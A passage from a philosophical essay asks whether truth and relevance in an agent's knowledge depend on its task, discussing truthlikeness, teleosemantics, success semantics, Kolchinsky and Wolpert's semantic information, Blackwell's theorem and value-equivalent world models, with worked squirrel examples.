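In the weather example, to decide whether the temperature or the wetness is the larger truth, we have to decide whether a hot, wet day is more like a hot, dry day or a cold, wet one. A farmer worried about drought and a farmer worried about frost could reasonably disagree. If their interests determine the answer, the measure depends on a purpose. If temperature and wetness count equally, both bits contain the same amount of truth, and the measure cannot explain why an agent should store the temperature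 for task A.

Amount of truth would also be a poor guide to what helps an agent. The distance from the oak to a squirrel's buried nut is the same kind of truth as the distance between two grains of sand, so it would presumably count for very little. The formation of stars would count for much more, though it is of no use to the squirrel. Even a perfect version of Treanor's measure would therefore measure how much an agent knows rather than provide a task-free measure of relevance.

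That difference lets a definition avoid part of Glukhov's objection. Relevance does depend on the task, but a definition could leave relevance out and accept that the squirrel knows how many mushrooms are on the stump. It would need another condition to deal with cases like Flint's camera, perhaps that the rest of the agent can use the information. Truth would also have to be independent of the task.

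## Does truth depend on the task as well?

A definition that drops relevance still requires knowledge to be true. Glukhov holds that truth, like relevance, is often a matter of degree and often defined with respect to a function and an environment. He gives no example for truth, and the claim could mean several things. A task might determine how accurate information has to be, or which of two mistakes is nearer the truth. Or an agent's function might determine what its stored information is about.

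### Accurate enough

Suppose a map shows a harbour wall 50 metres east of where it really is. A hiker could still use the map to find the harbour, but a captain who docked a ship by it would hit the wall. We might call the map true enough for the hiker but not for the captain, because their tasks determine how much error they can tolerate, perhaps 200 metres for the hiker and 2 metres for the captain. The error itself is 50 metres for both, since it depends only on the map and the harbour.

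A definition of knowledge can therefore do without a cut-off. It can count the map as containing the knowledge that the wall is within 50 metres of the marked spot, which is true. An agent's predictions have the same kind of error. If it predicts 12 degrees and the temperature is 15, it is wrong by 3 degrees whatever the forecast was for.

The philosopher J. L. Austin's example "France is hexagonal" is harder, because whether the sentence is true seems to depend on what it is used for. Austin thought it was good enough for a top-ranking general but not for a geographer, and that there was no point in insisting on a plain verdict of true or false. But the general means only that a hexagon roughly fits the borders, perhaps to within 100 kilometres, while a geographer who used the same words might mean to within one. Once we know which of these the speaker means, we can check it against the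 borders without asking about anyone's purpose. So a purpose can affect what a sentence means without affecting whether what it means is true.

Glukhov himself quotes the dictum that a map is not the territory, but a correct map is useful because its structure is similar to the territory's. If a map is useful because it is correct, then being correct cannot just mean being useful.

### Closer to the truth

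Information can also be wrong in several respects at once, and then there may be no single error to measure. Philosophers call closeness to the truth *truthlikeness*. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Truthlikeness* (2001) uses the number of planets in the solar system as an example. There are eight, so it is false to say there are nine, but nine is much closer to the truth than nine billion. Nearly everything an agent stores is slightly wrong, so a definition of knowledge that ignored closeness would exclude much of it.

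Karl Popper made the first serious attempt to define truthlikeness. He proposed that one theory is closer to the truth than another if it has more true consequences without more false ones, or fewer false consequences without fewer true ones. In 1974 Pavel Tichý and David Miller independently proved that, on this definition, no false theory is closer to the truth than any other. Someone who believes there are nine planets and then learns that the Sun is a star gains a truth, but also gains a new falsehood, that there are nine planets *and* the Sun is a star. Similarly, a theory that drops one falsehood while keeping another always loses some truths.

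Tichý suggested counting mistakes instead. Suppose the weather is hot, rainy and windy. Theory A, that it is cold, rainy and windy, contains one mistake. Theory B, that it is cold, dry and still, contains three, so A is closer to the truth.

Miller objected that the count depends on which words we use. Call the weather *Minnesotan* if it is hot if and only if it is rainy, so that hot, rainy days and cold, dry days are both Minnesotan. Call it *Arizonan* if it is hot if and only if it is windy. We can now describe the same weather in a different vocabulary:

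| | In the usual words | Mistakes | In the new words | Mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actual weather | hot, rainy, windy | 0 | hot, Minnesotan, Arizonan | 0 |
| Theory A | cold, rainy, windy | 1 | cold, not Minnesotan, not Arizonan | 3 |
| Theory B | cold, dry, still | 3 | cold, Minnesotan, Arizonan | 1 |

In the new words, B is closer to the truth than A.

Logic alone gives no reason to prefer either vocabulary. The new words look artificial because we needed "if and only if" to define them, but someone who had grown up with them would have to define ours the same way. For them, "rainy" would mean "hot if and only if Minnesotan".

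Some philosophers reply that certain words are better because they match real divisions in nature. David Armstrong thought developed science would have to discover which words these are. One sign might be that they describe causes. Rain wets the ground whether the day is hot or cold, but hot, rainy days and cold, dry days seem to share no effect that other days lack. If this reply is right, closeness to the truth depends on the world and not on anyone's task. But people who don't yet know which words match the real divisions may be unable to tell which of two theories is closer to the truth, even when they learn that it is raining.

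Tichý also replied that the two vocabularies do not express the same possibilities. In the usual vocabulary, a cold, rainy, windy day differs from a hot, rainy, windy one in only one respect, which makes them neighbours, but in the new vocabulary they differ in every respect. If a possibility's identity depends partly on which possibilities are its neighbours, then the two descriptions of theory A differ in meaning and can receive different scores without contradiction. But then two groups of forecasters could respond to the same evidence, each in its own vocabulary, and one would end up close to the truth while the other ended up far from it. To avoid this, we again need a reason to think one vocabulary is better.

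A task can give us a reason to prefer one theory to another, but not a reason to say that it is closer to the truth. If a squirrel's nuts rotted only in Minnesotan weather, theory B would lead it to protect them today and theory A would not, so B would be the better theory for the squirrel to have. But B would be better only in being more useful to the squirrel, which is the value of information again.

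Miller's example is a serious problem for anyone who wants a single score for closeness to the truth, including Treanor, whose measure of knowledge relies on how similar the world is to the way a person represents it. It is a much smaller problem for truth itself, because theories A and B are false in both vocabularies and the correct description is true in both. People who use the new words can also agree that theory A is right about the rain and the wind and wrong about the temperature. A definition of knowledge can therefore list what an agent gets right without combining those things into a single score.

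### What the information is about

Information has to be about something before it can be true or false. An earlier version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* gives the example of a belief that today is sunny. Its truth depends on both the weather and its being a belief about sunshine rather than, say, heat. The *content* of a belief or other internal state is what it represents. A pattern of activity in a squirrel's brain is neither true nor false until something gives it a content, such as that there is a nut under the oak.

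Correlation is not enough to explain how a belief can be wrong. The philosopher Fred Dretske defined a strict kind of correlation, *indication*. One thing indicates another only if, in the right background conditions, the first guarantees the second. Tree rings that indicate a tree's age therefore cannot indicate it wrongly. Since beliefs can be wrong, they must do something other than indicate.

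The claim that a state represents whatever causes it does not account for mistakes. Suppose you glimpse some crumpled paper blowing down the street and take it for a cat. If your "cat" state represented whatever caused it, it would represent cats or crumpled paper, and you would have made no mistake.

Dretske's solution was that a state represents what it has the *function* of indicating. In biology, a thing's function is usually what natural selection favoured it for doing. Hearts pump blood and also make a thumping noise, but only the pumping helped our ancestors survive, so pumping is the heart's function. A damaged heart still has this function even if it can no longer pump. In the same way, a state can have the function of indicating a cat and still fail to indicate one. Theories that explain content by function are called *teleosemantics*.

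The standard test case is a frog that shoots out its tongue at anything small, dark and moving. Some signal in its brain triggers the tongue, and philosophers have proposed several contents for this signal. They make a difference to when the frog is wrong:

| What goes past | "There is a fly" | "There is food" | "There is something small, dark and moving" |
|---|---|---|---|
| A fly | true | true | true |
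| A small, dark moth | false | true | true |
| A scrap of dead leaf in the wind | false | false | true |

The current *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* explains how the main theories choose between them. Ruth Millikan looks at the part of the animal that uses the signal, in this case the system that controls the tongue. This system's function is to feed the frog. When the signal helped it do so in the past, there was food in front of the frog, so for Millikan the signal means there is food. Karen Neander looks at the part that produces the signal. A frog's eyes respond to size, shade and movement but cannot detect whether something is nutritious, and natural selection cannot have favoured the eyes for an ability they never had. For Neander, the signal means there is something small, dark and moving. A frog can still be wrong on this view, as when frogs with certain kinds of brain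 damage try to catch an experimenter's hand, which is neither small nor dark.

The philosopher Jerry Fodor argued that this disagreement is a problem for the whole approach. If all the small, dark, moving things in a pond were flies, every snap at a small, dark, moving thing would also have been a snap at a fly, so natural selection could not have favoured one description over the other. We could describe the function either way, and the content would depend on our choice. Millikan and Neander can each answer that their theory picks out one description, but they pick different ones. Other philosophers favour "fly", or think that the frog's signal has no precise content.

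Paul Pietroski's story of the kimu shows how much can depend on the choice. The kimu are imaginary animals, all colour-blind until a mutation lets some of them see red. These kimu enjoy red things, so every morning they climb the nearest hill to look at the sunrise. This happens to keep them away from the snorf, predators that hunt in the valley at dawn, and the mutation spreads for that reason alone. On Millikan's theory, the state that sends a kimu uphill means there are fewer snorf that way. Pietroski objects that a kimu may never have seen a snorf, and that if someone planted a red flag in a crowd of snorf, the kimu would eagerly join them. On Neander's theory, the state means there is something red.

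### Function and task

If any of these theories is right, Glukhov is partly right too, because whether a state is true depends on what it represents, which depends on a function. But the function determines only what the state represents. If the frog's signal means that there is food, whether the signal is true depends on what is in front of the frog. When that is a dead leaf, the signal is false, even if the frog needs a meal.

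A function in this sense is also different from the task an agent is scored on. If a researcher puts a frog in a tank and scores it on how still it sits, the frog's signals keep the content they had in the pond, because their history has not changed. Similarly, a squirrel's information about its nuts keeps its content when we start scoring the squirrel on avoiding hawks. The content could eventually change if the new scoring were used to retrain the animal, since Millikan and most others hold that learning, like evolution, can create functions.

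A definition can also refer to function and still be general. "An organ is malfunctioning if it cannot perform its function" applies to hearts, kidneys and eyes without naming what any of them is for. Likewise, "a state is true if the world is as the state has the function of representing it" applies to frogs and squirrels without naming a task or a pond. The same definition applies in every pond, although what it counts as true differs. Glukhov's step from "truth depends on a function" to "knowledge depends on a specialised problem formulation" overlooks that a definition can mention functions in general without having to specify one.

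Defenders of a general definition might prefer an account of content that doesn't rely on functions, but one is hard to find. Fodor's rival theory refers to "intact" perceivers, who are presumably people whose senses function properly. Whether evolution tends to give animals true states or merely useful ones is a further question.

### Swampman

The best-known objection to teleosemantics comes from a story that Donald Davidson told in 1987. Lightning strikes a dead tree in a swamp, destroys Davidson's body as he stands nearby, and by coincidence turns the tree into an exact physical copy of him. The copy, Swampman, moves into Davidson's house and seems to write philosophy articles, and nobody can tell the difference. *On Swampkinds* (Millikan, 1996) begins with Davidson's verdict that Swampman has no thoughts. Swampman cannot recognise Davidson's friends, because he has never met them.

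Teleosemantics has the same consequence. Nothing in Swampman came about through evolution or learning, so on this view his parts have no functions and his states have no content. Many people find this very hard to believe. In *What really lives in the swamp*, Richmond imagines Swampman discussing his career. He can weigh the job market and the risk that someone will automate swamp prowling, and he gives thoughtful answers to questions about his career. It seems odd to deny that these answers are about anything.

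Millikan replies that our intuitions about Swampman are mistaken, as intuitions about water could be. In 1700, people recognised water by how it looked and tasted. If they had found a liquid that looked and tasted the same but was not H₂O, they would have wrongly called it water. Millikan thinks that representations are also a real kind with a hidden nature, but that this nature is historical. Real kinds are groups that support many reliable generalisations. We can generalise from one person's beliefs to another's because people have a common ancestry and learn in similar ways, whereas Swampman resembles us only by accident. Biologists already classify some things by their history. If being a squirrel means being descended from squirrels, an animal that formed by chance in a swamp would not be a squirrel, however closely it resembled one.

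Dretske made a similar point by imagining that a freak storm in a junkyard assembles a copy of his old Tercel, identical except that the needle on its fuel gauge does not move as the tank empties. Nobody designed this gauge to measure fuel or anything else, so Dretske argued that it isn't broken, even though we would be tempted to call it that.

These replies make teleosemantics easier to accept as a theory of actual animals, but they help less in defining knowledge for any possible agent. Imagine a swamp squirrel that appears in the wood, runs to the oak and digs up a nut. On Millikan's view it knew nothing about the nut, though an ordinary squirrel with the same brain would have. Flint hoped to find out what a machine knows by examining its internals, but if content depends on history, examining them is not enough. The problem is smaller in practice, because trained programs have a known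 history and a copy of one does not resemble the original by accident.

A different theory of functions can give Swampman content. Bence Nanay counts something as a function if it would contribute to the organism's fitness, whatever its past. Gualtiero Piccinini defines functions by their regular contribution to goals such as survival and reproduction. Swampman's eyes help him avoid walking into trees, so on Nanay's view they could have a function from the start. But then what a state represents depends on what would help the agent now, which brings content closer to depending on a task.

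### Truth and successful action

In 1927, Frank Ramsey suggested a more direct connection between truth and action. In his example, a chicken refuses to eat a caterpillar, and refusing is useful if and only if the caterpillar is poisonous. Ramsey proposed that we could call the refusal a belief that the caterpillar is poisonous, and that this belief is true if the caterpillar is poisonous.

In 1990 J. T. Whyte developed this idea into *success semantics*. According to Whyte, a belief is true under whatever condition guarantees that the actions it leads to will satisfy the agent's desires, and this has to work for any desire the belief might combine with. The last part is important. Take a squirrel with a belief that makes it dig under the oak:

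- If it wants to eat, digging succeeds as long as there is anything edible there, including a mushroom.
- If it wants something to store until spring, digging succeeds only if there is something there that keeps, such as a nut.

A mushroom would satisfy only the first desire, but a nut would satisfy both. As we consider more desires, the condition gets more specific, until the belief is plausibly about a nut. Success semantics thus explains truth in terms of success without choosing a task. If the squirrel no longer wants to eat but wants to lead a rival away from the nut, it acts differently, but its belief is true under the same condition.

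One difficulty for the theory is that actions usually depend on many beliefs at once, since the squirrel must also be right about which tree is the oak. Another is that they depend on conditions about which the agent may have no beliefs. If the ground has frozen overnight, the squirrel will fail to dig up the nut even though the nut is there. The theory seems to imply that every failure is due to a false belief, which is implausible. *Ramsey's Principle Re-Situated* defends the theory by arguing that the beliefs whose truth guarantees success can be mostly implicit, so the agent does not have to represent every possible obstacle. González de Prado Salas (2018), in *Still Unsuccessful*, argues that the revised versions of the theory leave problems unsolved.

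Uncertain beliefs are also hard for the theory to handle, which matters because many artificial agents store probabilities. In an example from *Success Semantics and Partial Belief*, Ida is 50% confident that something is true. Someone offers her a free bet that pays $500 if it is false, and she takes it because she wants money. Her action succeeds if the thing is false, so the theory seems to imply that her partial belief is that it is false. Defenders answer that we should consider only what she would do if she were sure it was true. She would then have no reason to take the bet, so the example would not count against the theory, but the paper disputes this answer.

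Whyte's theory also risks being circular. An action succeeds when it satisfies a desire, so we need to know what the agent desires before we can work out what it believes. David Papineau, who adapted the theory, uses functions to define what an agent desires. He says a desire is for the effect that evolution favoured it for producing, or the effect that rewarded the individual in its recent past.

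For an agent that maximises reward, the reward might define success without anyone interpreting the agent's desires. But a single reward may not be enough to determine what the agent's beliefs are about. If the squirrel only ever dug to eat at once, nothing in its success would distinguish a belief about nuts from a belief about food. Silver and colleagues would answer that keeping hunger low all winter gives the squirrel many smaller goals, such as storing nuts and misleading rivals. If they are right, those goals could determine what its beliefs are about, as different desires do in Whyte's account.

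## Can an agent's own survival serve as the task?

Every measure of relevance so far has needed someone to choose a task, or at least something worth predicting. But an animal already seems to have the task of staying alive. A squirrel that stops finding food will die, whatever score an observer gives it. If relevance is judged by survival, some information might be relevant to the squirrel without anyone choosing a goal for it.

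Kolchinsky and Wolpert (2018), in *Semantic information, autonomous agency, and nonequilibrium statistical physics*, defined *semantic information* as the information about its environment that a physical system needs to keep existing. They objected to measures that start from an assigned goal, because the information then has meaning for the scientist who assigned the goal and not for the system. They also decided against teleosemantics, because it applies only to things with a history of selection and they wanted a definition to cover rocks, hurricanes and newly made artificial cells.

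### How the definition works

The method compares what happens to a system with its information and without it:

1. Choose a system, such as a squirrel, and treat the rest of its world as the environment.
2. Choose a starting distribution, which gives the probability of each combination of system and environment. For example, the squirrel's memory might always match the nut's location.
3. Choose a time span, such as one winter.
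4. Measure the system's *viability*, or how well it has kept itself in existence, at the end of that time.
5. Go back to the start, scramble the correlation between the system and its environment, and let the same time pass. This is like putting each squirrel in some other squirrel's wood.
6. Scramble only part of the correlation, in every possible way, and find the least information that leaves viability unchanged.

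Kolchinsky and Wolpert measure viability by entropy with a minus sign in front:

V = Σ p(x) log₂ p(x)

Here p(x) is the probability that the system ends up in state x. If the system is equally likely to end up in any of eight states, V is −3 bits, and if it always ends up in the same state, V is 0. They chose entropy partly because there are vastly more ways to arrange a squirrel's atoms into a dead squirrel than into a live one, so a squirrel whose final state could be almost anything is probably dead.

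Low entropy does not guarantee survival, however, since a squirrel that froze solid would also have low entropy. Kolchinsky and Wolpert acknowledge this kind of problem and mention another possible measure, the probability that the system is in a state where it can still maintain itself. But to use that measure, someone has to specify those states, which is extremely hard even when the system is a bacterium.

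They then define three quantities:

- The *value of information* is the system's actual viability minus its viability when all the information is scrambled.
- The *amount of semantic information* is the least mutual information that keeps viability at its actual level.
- *Semantic efficiency* is the amount of semantic information divided by all the mutual information the system has.

Their value of information uses a different score from the one in decision theory, and it can also be negative. In decision theory, an agent without the signal chooses the best action it can, so a free signal never has a negative value. In this method, the system keeps behaving as it did before but with scrambled information, and it may do better that way, which means the original information was harmful.

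### A squirrel and five trees

A simplified version of the paper's example shows how to calculate these quantities. Five trees stand in a row, numbered 1 to 5, and a single nut is equally likely to be under any of them. A squirrel starts at tree 3 and eats the nut as soon as it reaches the nut's tree or a tree next to it. If the nut isn't within reach at the start, the squirrel walks to the tree it remembers, and it starves if it doesn't find the nut on the way. Viability is the probability that the squirrel survives.

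If the squirrel always remembers the right tree, it always survives, so its viability is 1. Its memory has log₂ 5 ≈ 2.32 bits of mutual information with the nut's location.

If we scramble the memory completely, the squirrel still survives when the nut is under tree 2, 3 or 4, which it can reach from the start. When the nut is under tree 1, it survives only if its memory sends it to tree 1 or 2, which has a probability of 2/5. The same is true at the other end of the row. Its viability is therefore 3/5 + (2/5 × 2/5) = 0.76, and the value of the information is 1 − 0.76 = 0.24.

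But the squirrel did not need all of its information. We can scramble its memory among trees 2, 3 and 4 without putting it in danger, as long as it can still tell those trees from tree 1 and tree 5. The information that remains is

(1/5) log₂ 5 + (3/5) log₂ (5/3) + (1/5) log₂ 5 ≈ 1.37 bits

Any further scrambling would sometimes kill the squirrel, so it has 1.37 bits of semantic information and a semantic efficiency of 1.37/2.32 ≈ 0.6. Kolchinsky and Wolpert get the same two figures for their food-seeking agent. Their agent's value of information is 22.1 bits, because they measure viability by entropy and give the dead state an entropy of 100 bits.

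Kolchinsky and Wolpert also modelled an agent that knows exactly where the food is and walks away from it. This agent again has 1.37 bits of semantic information, but the information's value is −13.7 bits. They suggest that negative values are how a system can "misrepresent" the world. That seems wrong here, because the agent's stored information about the food is accurate and only its response is bad. The value measures whether information helps the agent survive, so a definition of knowledge would still need a separate condition for truth.

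You also can't tell from the amount of information whether it helps. In *Causal Information Exchange as a Necessary Condition for Adaptive Regulation*, LuValle, Uthamacumaran and Zenil (2026) built two controllers that pass on exactly the same information from their sensors, but one succeeds at its task and the other fails.

### Rocks, hurricanes and birds

A rock in a field is correlated with its surroundings, but its survival does not depend on that correlation. Kolchinsky and Wolpert imagine swapping rocks between fields and waiting a year. The swapped rocks are about as likely to have crumbled as rocks left in place, so the value of their information is close to zero. The same reasoning excludes Flint's rock in orbit, even though its electrons record information about human affairs.

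Hurricanes are more active than rocks, since they need a constant supply of energy from warm water. But a hurricane moved to another stretch of warm ocean would be doing about as well an hour later, so its information has little value too. Birds that store food for the winter, however, can't find their stores if we put them in random forests, and more of them die.

The definition also separates useful from useless information in the same agent. Suppose a squirrel stores 1 bit about which of two places has food and 1,000 other bits that make no difference to its survival, including a count of the mushrooms on a stump. Only the bit about food is semantic information.

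However, the definition has the same problem with Flint's ship as his own last definition. If the ship is certain to sink, scrambling the crew's map does not affect their survival, so under this definition the map contains no semantic information. The definition also would not help the owner of Flint's robot vacuum cleaner, because the vacuum cleaner's understanding of human psychology would count only if it helped the vacuum cleaner last longer.

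### Foragers and bacteria

Later researchers have mostly applied the definition to simulated organisms, where they can scramble information and count deaths. In *Semantic information in a model of resource gathering agents* (2023), Sowinski, Carroll-Nellenback and colleagues simulated a forager that detects food within a distance R and picks up any food within a smaller distance r. They measured viability by the forager's expected lifetime and scrambled its information by adding errors to the direction in which it sensed food. They ran the simulation 10,000 times at each of 200 levels of error.

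Small errors hardly affected the forager's lifetime, but beyond a certain point it fell steeply. Geometry explains where this happens. Suppose r is half of R, and the forager detects food at the edge of its range. It can set off up to 30 degrees to either side and still pass close enough to pick the food up. Knowing the direction this well narrows a full circle to one sixth of a circle, which takes log₂ 6 ≈ 2.6 bits. In general, the forager needs

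log₂ (π / arcsin(r/R)) bits

each time it detects food. This threshold stayed the same when Sowinski and colleagues changed the forager's speed or its way of searching, and when they used its median lifetime instead of the average.

*Semantic Information in MC* (Brand, Wang and colleagues, 2024) simulates a bacterium that swims straight while it senses increasing food and otherwise turns at random. The researchers limited how many nutrients it could sense at once, from none to nine, and counted a limit as sufficient if its survival rate fell by no more than 10%. When food was scarce, the bacterium needed to sense only three nutrients at once. When the source produced two or three times as much food, it needed to sense four, because it often reached a limit of three and then could no longer tell where there was more food.

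### What still has to be chosen

The bacterium's result shows that the amount of semantic information depends on the environment, and its value does too. Sowinski and colleagues found that a forager with enough food around becomes practically immortal even if its sense of direction is completely random. Similarly, if someone left food out for a squirrel every day, its memory of the nuts would stop being semantic information, though the memory would be just as accurate.

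The time span also matters. Scrambling a squirrel's memory of where its nuts are would not affect whether it is alive in an hour, but could kill it by spring. Over a hundred years it would again make no difference, because the squirrel would be dead either way. For humans, Kolchinsky and Wolpert suggest choosing a time between about 100 milliseconds, our fastest reaction time, and 100 years.

We also have to decide where the system ends. One of their examples is a person with an artificial pancreas, a device that measures blood sugar and delivers insulin. The information that keeps the person alive is internal if the device is part of the system, but if the device is part of the environment, it is information the environment has about the person. The system can even include all the living things on a planet, as in *Exo-Daisy World* (2024). LuValle and colleagues therefore treat the boundary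 and the time span as part of specifying an experiment.

The choice of starting distribution is less obvious but just as important. Semantic information does not depend on a system's history, so unlike teleosemantics, it could give the swamp squirrel knowledge of its nut. Whether it does depends on that choice, because a correlation needs more than one case. Memories are correlated with nuts among swamp squirrels whose memories happen to be right, but the correlation almost disappears if we include every squirrel the lightning might have produced, since most of their memories are wrong.

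Kolchinsky and Wolpert suggest making these choices objectively, by picking the system, time span and starting distribution that give the most semantic information or the highest value. They leave open which of the two to maximise. This might be a good way to detect agents, but it would describe the environment where a squirrel would benefit most from its information, which may not be the wood where it lives.

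Someone also has to choose what counts as viability. Kolchinsky and Wolpert admit that it is "exogenously determined by the scientist", much like the assigned goals they criticise. They reply that it at least applies to every physical system, and that it may be derivable from how the system and environment behave. In *The Physics of Life* (2025), Bartlett, Eckford and colleagues, including Kolchinsky, go further and say that viability emerges from that behaviour rather than being imposed from outside. *Viability Space Decomposition* (2026) shows how much can be derived at present. Its method sorts starting conditions into those that lead to an agent's death and those from which it survives indefinitely, but someone must first define the limits within which the agent counts as alive.

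The definition can still be general, because it can refer to an environment and a time span without specifying them, just as the definition of a malfunctioning organ can refer to a function without specifying which one. The same formula applies to squirrels and bacteria, and nobody has to write a separate objective for each of their abilities. But the formula is general only because it gives every system the same task, survival, which doesn't suit every agent.

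### Agents that aim at something else

Suppose a hawk attacks a nest of three young squirrels. Their mother knows where they are, draws the hawk away, and dies, but the young survive. If we had scrambled her information about the nest, she would have stayed away and survived, and the young would have died. Measured by her own survival, the value of her information is 0 − 1 = −1. The definition therefore puts her in the same class as the agent that walks away from its food, even though she used her knowledge of where her young were to save them.

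We could instead treat the family as the system. Three squirrels survive with the information and only the mother survives without it, so its value is 3 − 1 = +2. But the sign of the value then depends on where we draw the system's boundary. We could also give the mother a goal besides survival. Bartlett and colleagues count growth and replication, along with survival, as goals that organisms have in themselves. Adding a goal fits her behaviour better, but someone then has to decide how to weigh her life against her offspring's lives. *The Natural Philosophy of Economic Information* (2021) puts the definition into an evolutionary framework, which could explain why a mother would die for her young, but this brings back the history of selection that Kolchinsky and Wolpert wanted to do without.

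Machines that serve people are a harder case. A kitchen robot may know which plates are dirty, but it would run for just as long if we scrambled this information, so the information is not semantic. Kolchinsky and Wolpert point out that almost any goal requires an agent to keep existing. This is a good reason to think that information a robot needs to survive is also relevant to cleaning, but not that information relevant to cleaning helps the robot survive.

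A defender could say that the owner will eventually throw away a robot that can't tell clean plates from dirty ones, so the information does help the robot survive in the long run. But then the information is semantic only because the owner wants clean plates, so the definition still depends on a task, which is now part of the environment.

Another reply is that the robot has no goals of its own, so nothing is meaningful to it. *A Matter of Time* (2026) similarly distinguishes an organism, whose goal-directedness consists in maintaining the conditions of its own existence, from a machine whose designer assigns its goal. This reply is consistent, but using it in a definition of knowledge would have a serious drawback, because a chess program would then know nothing about chess unless playing well helped to keep it running.

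### Replacing survival with another score

The method works equally well with a different score in place of viability, and several researchers have used it this way. Artificial cells are not alive, so *Exploring Information and Communication Theories for Synthetic Cell Research* proposes replacing existence with the performance of operations that are "significant for the observer". *A Role for Bottom-Up Synthetic Cells in the Internet of Bio-Nano Things?* describes cells meant to detect chemical signals and respond by making a toxin that kills cancer cells. Their semantic information is the information they need to perform this task.

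Wolpert now allows a range of viability scores. In *What does it mean for a system to compute?*, Wolpert and Korbel (2025) suggest that viability could be measured by the work an agent needs to do to reach some desired state, or by the amount of carbon or phosphorus it gains. *Intelligence as Useful Structure* (2026) similarly counts only information about the parts of the world that matter for a "viability or goal criterion".

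This solves the kitchen robot problem, since we can score the robot on clean plates. But the standard no longer comes from the system, which is what distinguished the definition from decision theory.

Lekić, Zoofaghari and colleagues (2025), in *On Drug Delivery System Parameter Optimisation via Semantic Information Theory*, show that the standard for meaningful information can even be the system's death. Their system is a cancer cell, which they aim to kill with as little of a drug as possible. In their simulation, releasing about 2,909 drug particles per second brought the cell's viability almost to zero, and raising the rate to 4,000 lowered it by only another 0.01. They define semantic information as the least information capacity between the cell and its surroundings at which the cell's viability is about as low as it can get. This is a sensible way to avoid wasting a drug, but the information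 is meaningful to the doctor, because it helps to destroy the system that receives it.

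## Can usefulness for every task replace usefulness for one?

Survival is the wrong task for defining what a kitchen robot knows, and any other single task would be wrong for some agent. A definition of knowledge might avoid choosing a task by considering every task at once, so that information counts as knowledge if it helps whatever the agent is trying to do. Statisticians and AI researchers have proved several theorems about such information, and about what an agent must know to do many different things.

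### Signals that are better for every task

Suppose a squirrel gets a signal of whether the day is hot or cold, and the signal is right 90% of the time. A second squirrel gets the same signal, except that a fault flips it 20% of the time. The second squirrel's signal is right if it started out right and the fault didn't flip it, or if it started out wrong and the fault did. That happens (0.9 × 0.8) + (0.1 × 0.2) = 74% of the time.

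The first squirrel can do at least as well as the second at any task, because it could flip its own signal at random 20% of the time and then do whatever the second squirrel would do. Statisticians call the second signal a *garbling* of the first, because adding noise to the first could produce it.

Less obviously, garbling is the only way for one signal to be at least as good as another at everything. The statistician Blackwell (1951), in *Comparison of Experiments*, proved this for a world with two possible states and did not know whether it held for more. Others soon proved it for signals with finitely many values, and Blackwell (1953), in *Equivalent Comparisons of Experiments*, removed that restriction. A recent review, *The Theorems of Dr. David Blackwell and Their Contributions to Artificial Intelligence* (2026), states the theorem as three conditions on signals σ and σ′. If any one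 of them holds, so do the other two:

- σ′ is a garbling of σ.
- Any strategy an agent could carry out with σ′, it could also carry out with σ.
- Every agent that makes the best use of its information does at least as well with σ as with σ′, whatever its task and whatever it believed beforehand.

The lecture notes *Information and Learning in Economic Theory* (2022) give a short proof that the last condition implies the first. Suppose σ′ is not a garbling of σ. Then σ′ allows some pattern of behaviour that σ does not. An agent can mix any two patterns that σ allows by tossing a coin, so these patterns form a convex set. A flat surface therefore separates the extra pattern from this set. The slope of that surface gives a payoff for each action in each state of the world, and these payoffs define a task at which an agent does strictly better with σ′ than with σ.

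Neither bit in the weather example was more useful than the other for every task, because adding noise to a record of the temperature can't turn it into a record of the wetness, or vice versa. A record that contains both bits ranks above either one, because each bit is a garbling of that record.

Blackwell's ordering can be defined without naming a task, but it leaves many pairs of signals unranked. Mutual information ranks every pair, although its ranking doesn't hold for every task. Suppose again that a nut is equally likely to be under any of eight trees. One squirrel remembers which half of the wood the nut is in, which is 1 bit. Another remembers only whether the nut is under tree 1, which is about 0.54 bits. If the task is to say whether the nut is under tree 1, a squirrel with no memory should say no, and it will be right 7/8 of the time. The squirrel with 1 bit should always say no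 too, because even when the nut is in the same half as tree 1, the chance that it is under tree 1 is only 1/4. It therefore does no better than the squirrel with no memory, while the squirrel with 0.54 bits is always right.

To get a single score that covers all tasks, someone has to weight them. If tasks A and B come up equally often, the temperature bit and the wetness bit are each worth 1/4 on average. If task A comes up nine times out of ten, they are worth 0.45 and 0.05. Mutual information contains a weighting too. It equals the value of information in one particular task, where an agent gives each possibility a probability and is scored by the logarithm of the probability it gave to the truth.

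An agent that cares only about accuracy still needs a weighting. Pruss (2025) asked when one experiment leads to at least as much expected accuracy as another under every *proper scoring rule*, meaning every way of scoring probabilities that gives an agent no reason to misreport its own. He found that Blackwell had in effect answered this in 1953. An agent that wants only accurate beliefs therefore faces the same incomplete ranking as one with practical goals, and has to choose a scoring rule to complete it.

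The ordering also doesn't depend on whether a signal is true. Suppose an agent stores "cold" on every hot day and "hot" on every cold day. Its bit ranks equal to a correct one, because a user who knew about the reversal could undo it. Blackwell's theorem concerns what the best possible user could do with a signal, so a definition of knowledge based on it would still need a condition for truth, or for how the agent actually uses the bit.

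### False models that plan perfectly

A world model used for planning has to be accurate, because the planner uses its predictions without correcting them, but it may not have to be accurate about everything. *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Grimm, Barreto and colleagues, 2020) works out how much the model has to get right. Silver and Singh, who co-wrote *Reward is Enough*, also worked on this paper.

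Many planning methods repeat one calculation:

T_π v(s) = E[r(s, a) + γ v(s′)]

Here the function *v* assigns a value to every state, *a* is the action that policy π takes in state *s*, *r* is the reward, and *s′* is the next state. The number γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. Two models are *value equivalent* for a set of policies and a set of functions if this calculation gives the same answer with either model for every policy and function in those sets.

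Suppose a squirrel shakes a branch, and an acorn, a hazelnut or nothing falls. A false model could say that hazelnuts never fall:

| | Acorn | Hazelnut | Nothing | Average if either nut is worth 10 | Average if an acorn is worth 10 and a hazelnut 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True probabilities | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 6 | 3.6 |
| False model | 0.6 | 0 | 0.4 | 6 | 6 |

A squirrel that values both nuts equally can plan perfectly with the false model. If it comes to prefer acorns, the model will make it overrate the branch. In this case two functions are enough to rule out every false model, because only the true probabilities give averages of both 6 and 3.6.

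The same thing happens in general. Grimm and colleagues proved that adding policies or functions can only reduce the set of value-equivalent models, and that the true model always stays in it. With every policy and every function, only the true model is left, or no model at all if the agent is unable to represent the true one. They also worked out how fast the set shrinks. With |S| states, |A| actions, *m* independent policies and *k* independent functions, the number of dimensions in which the model's probabilities can still vary is at most

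|S| (|S||A| − mk)

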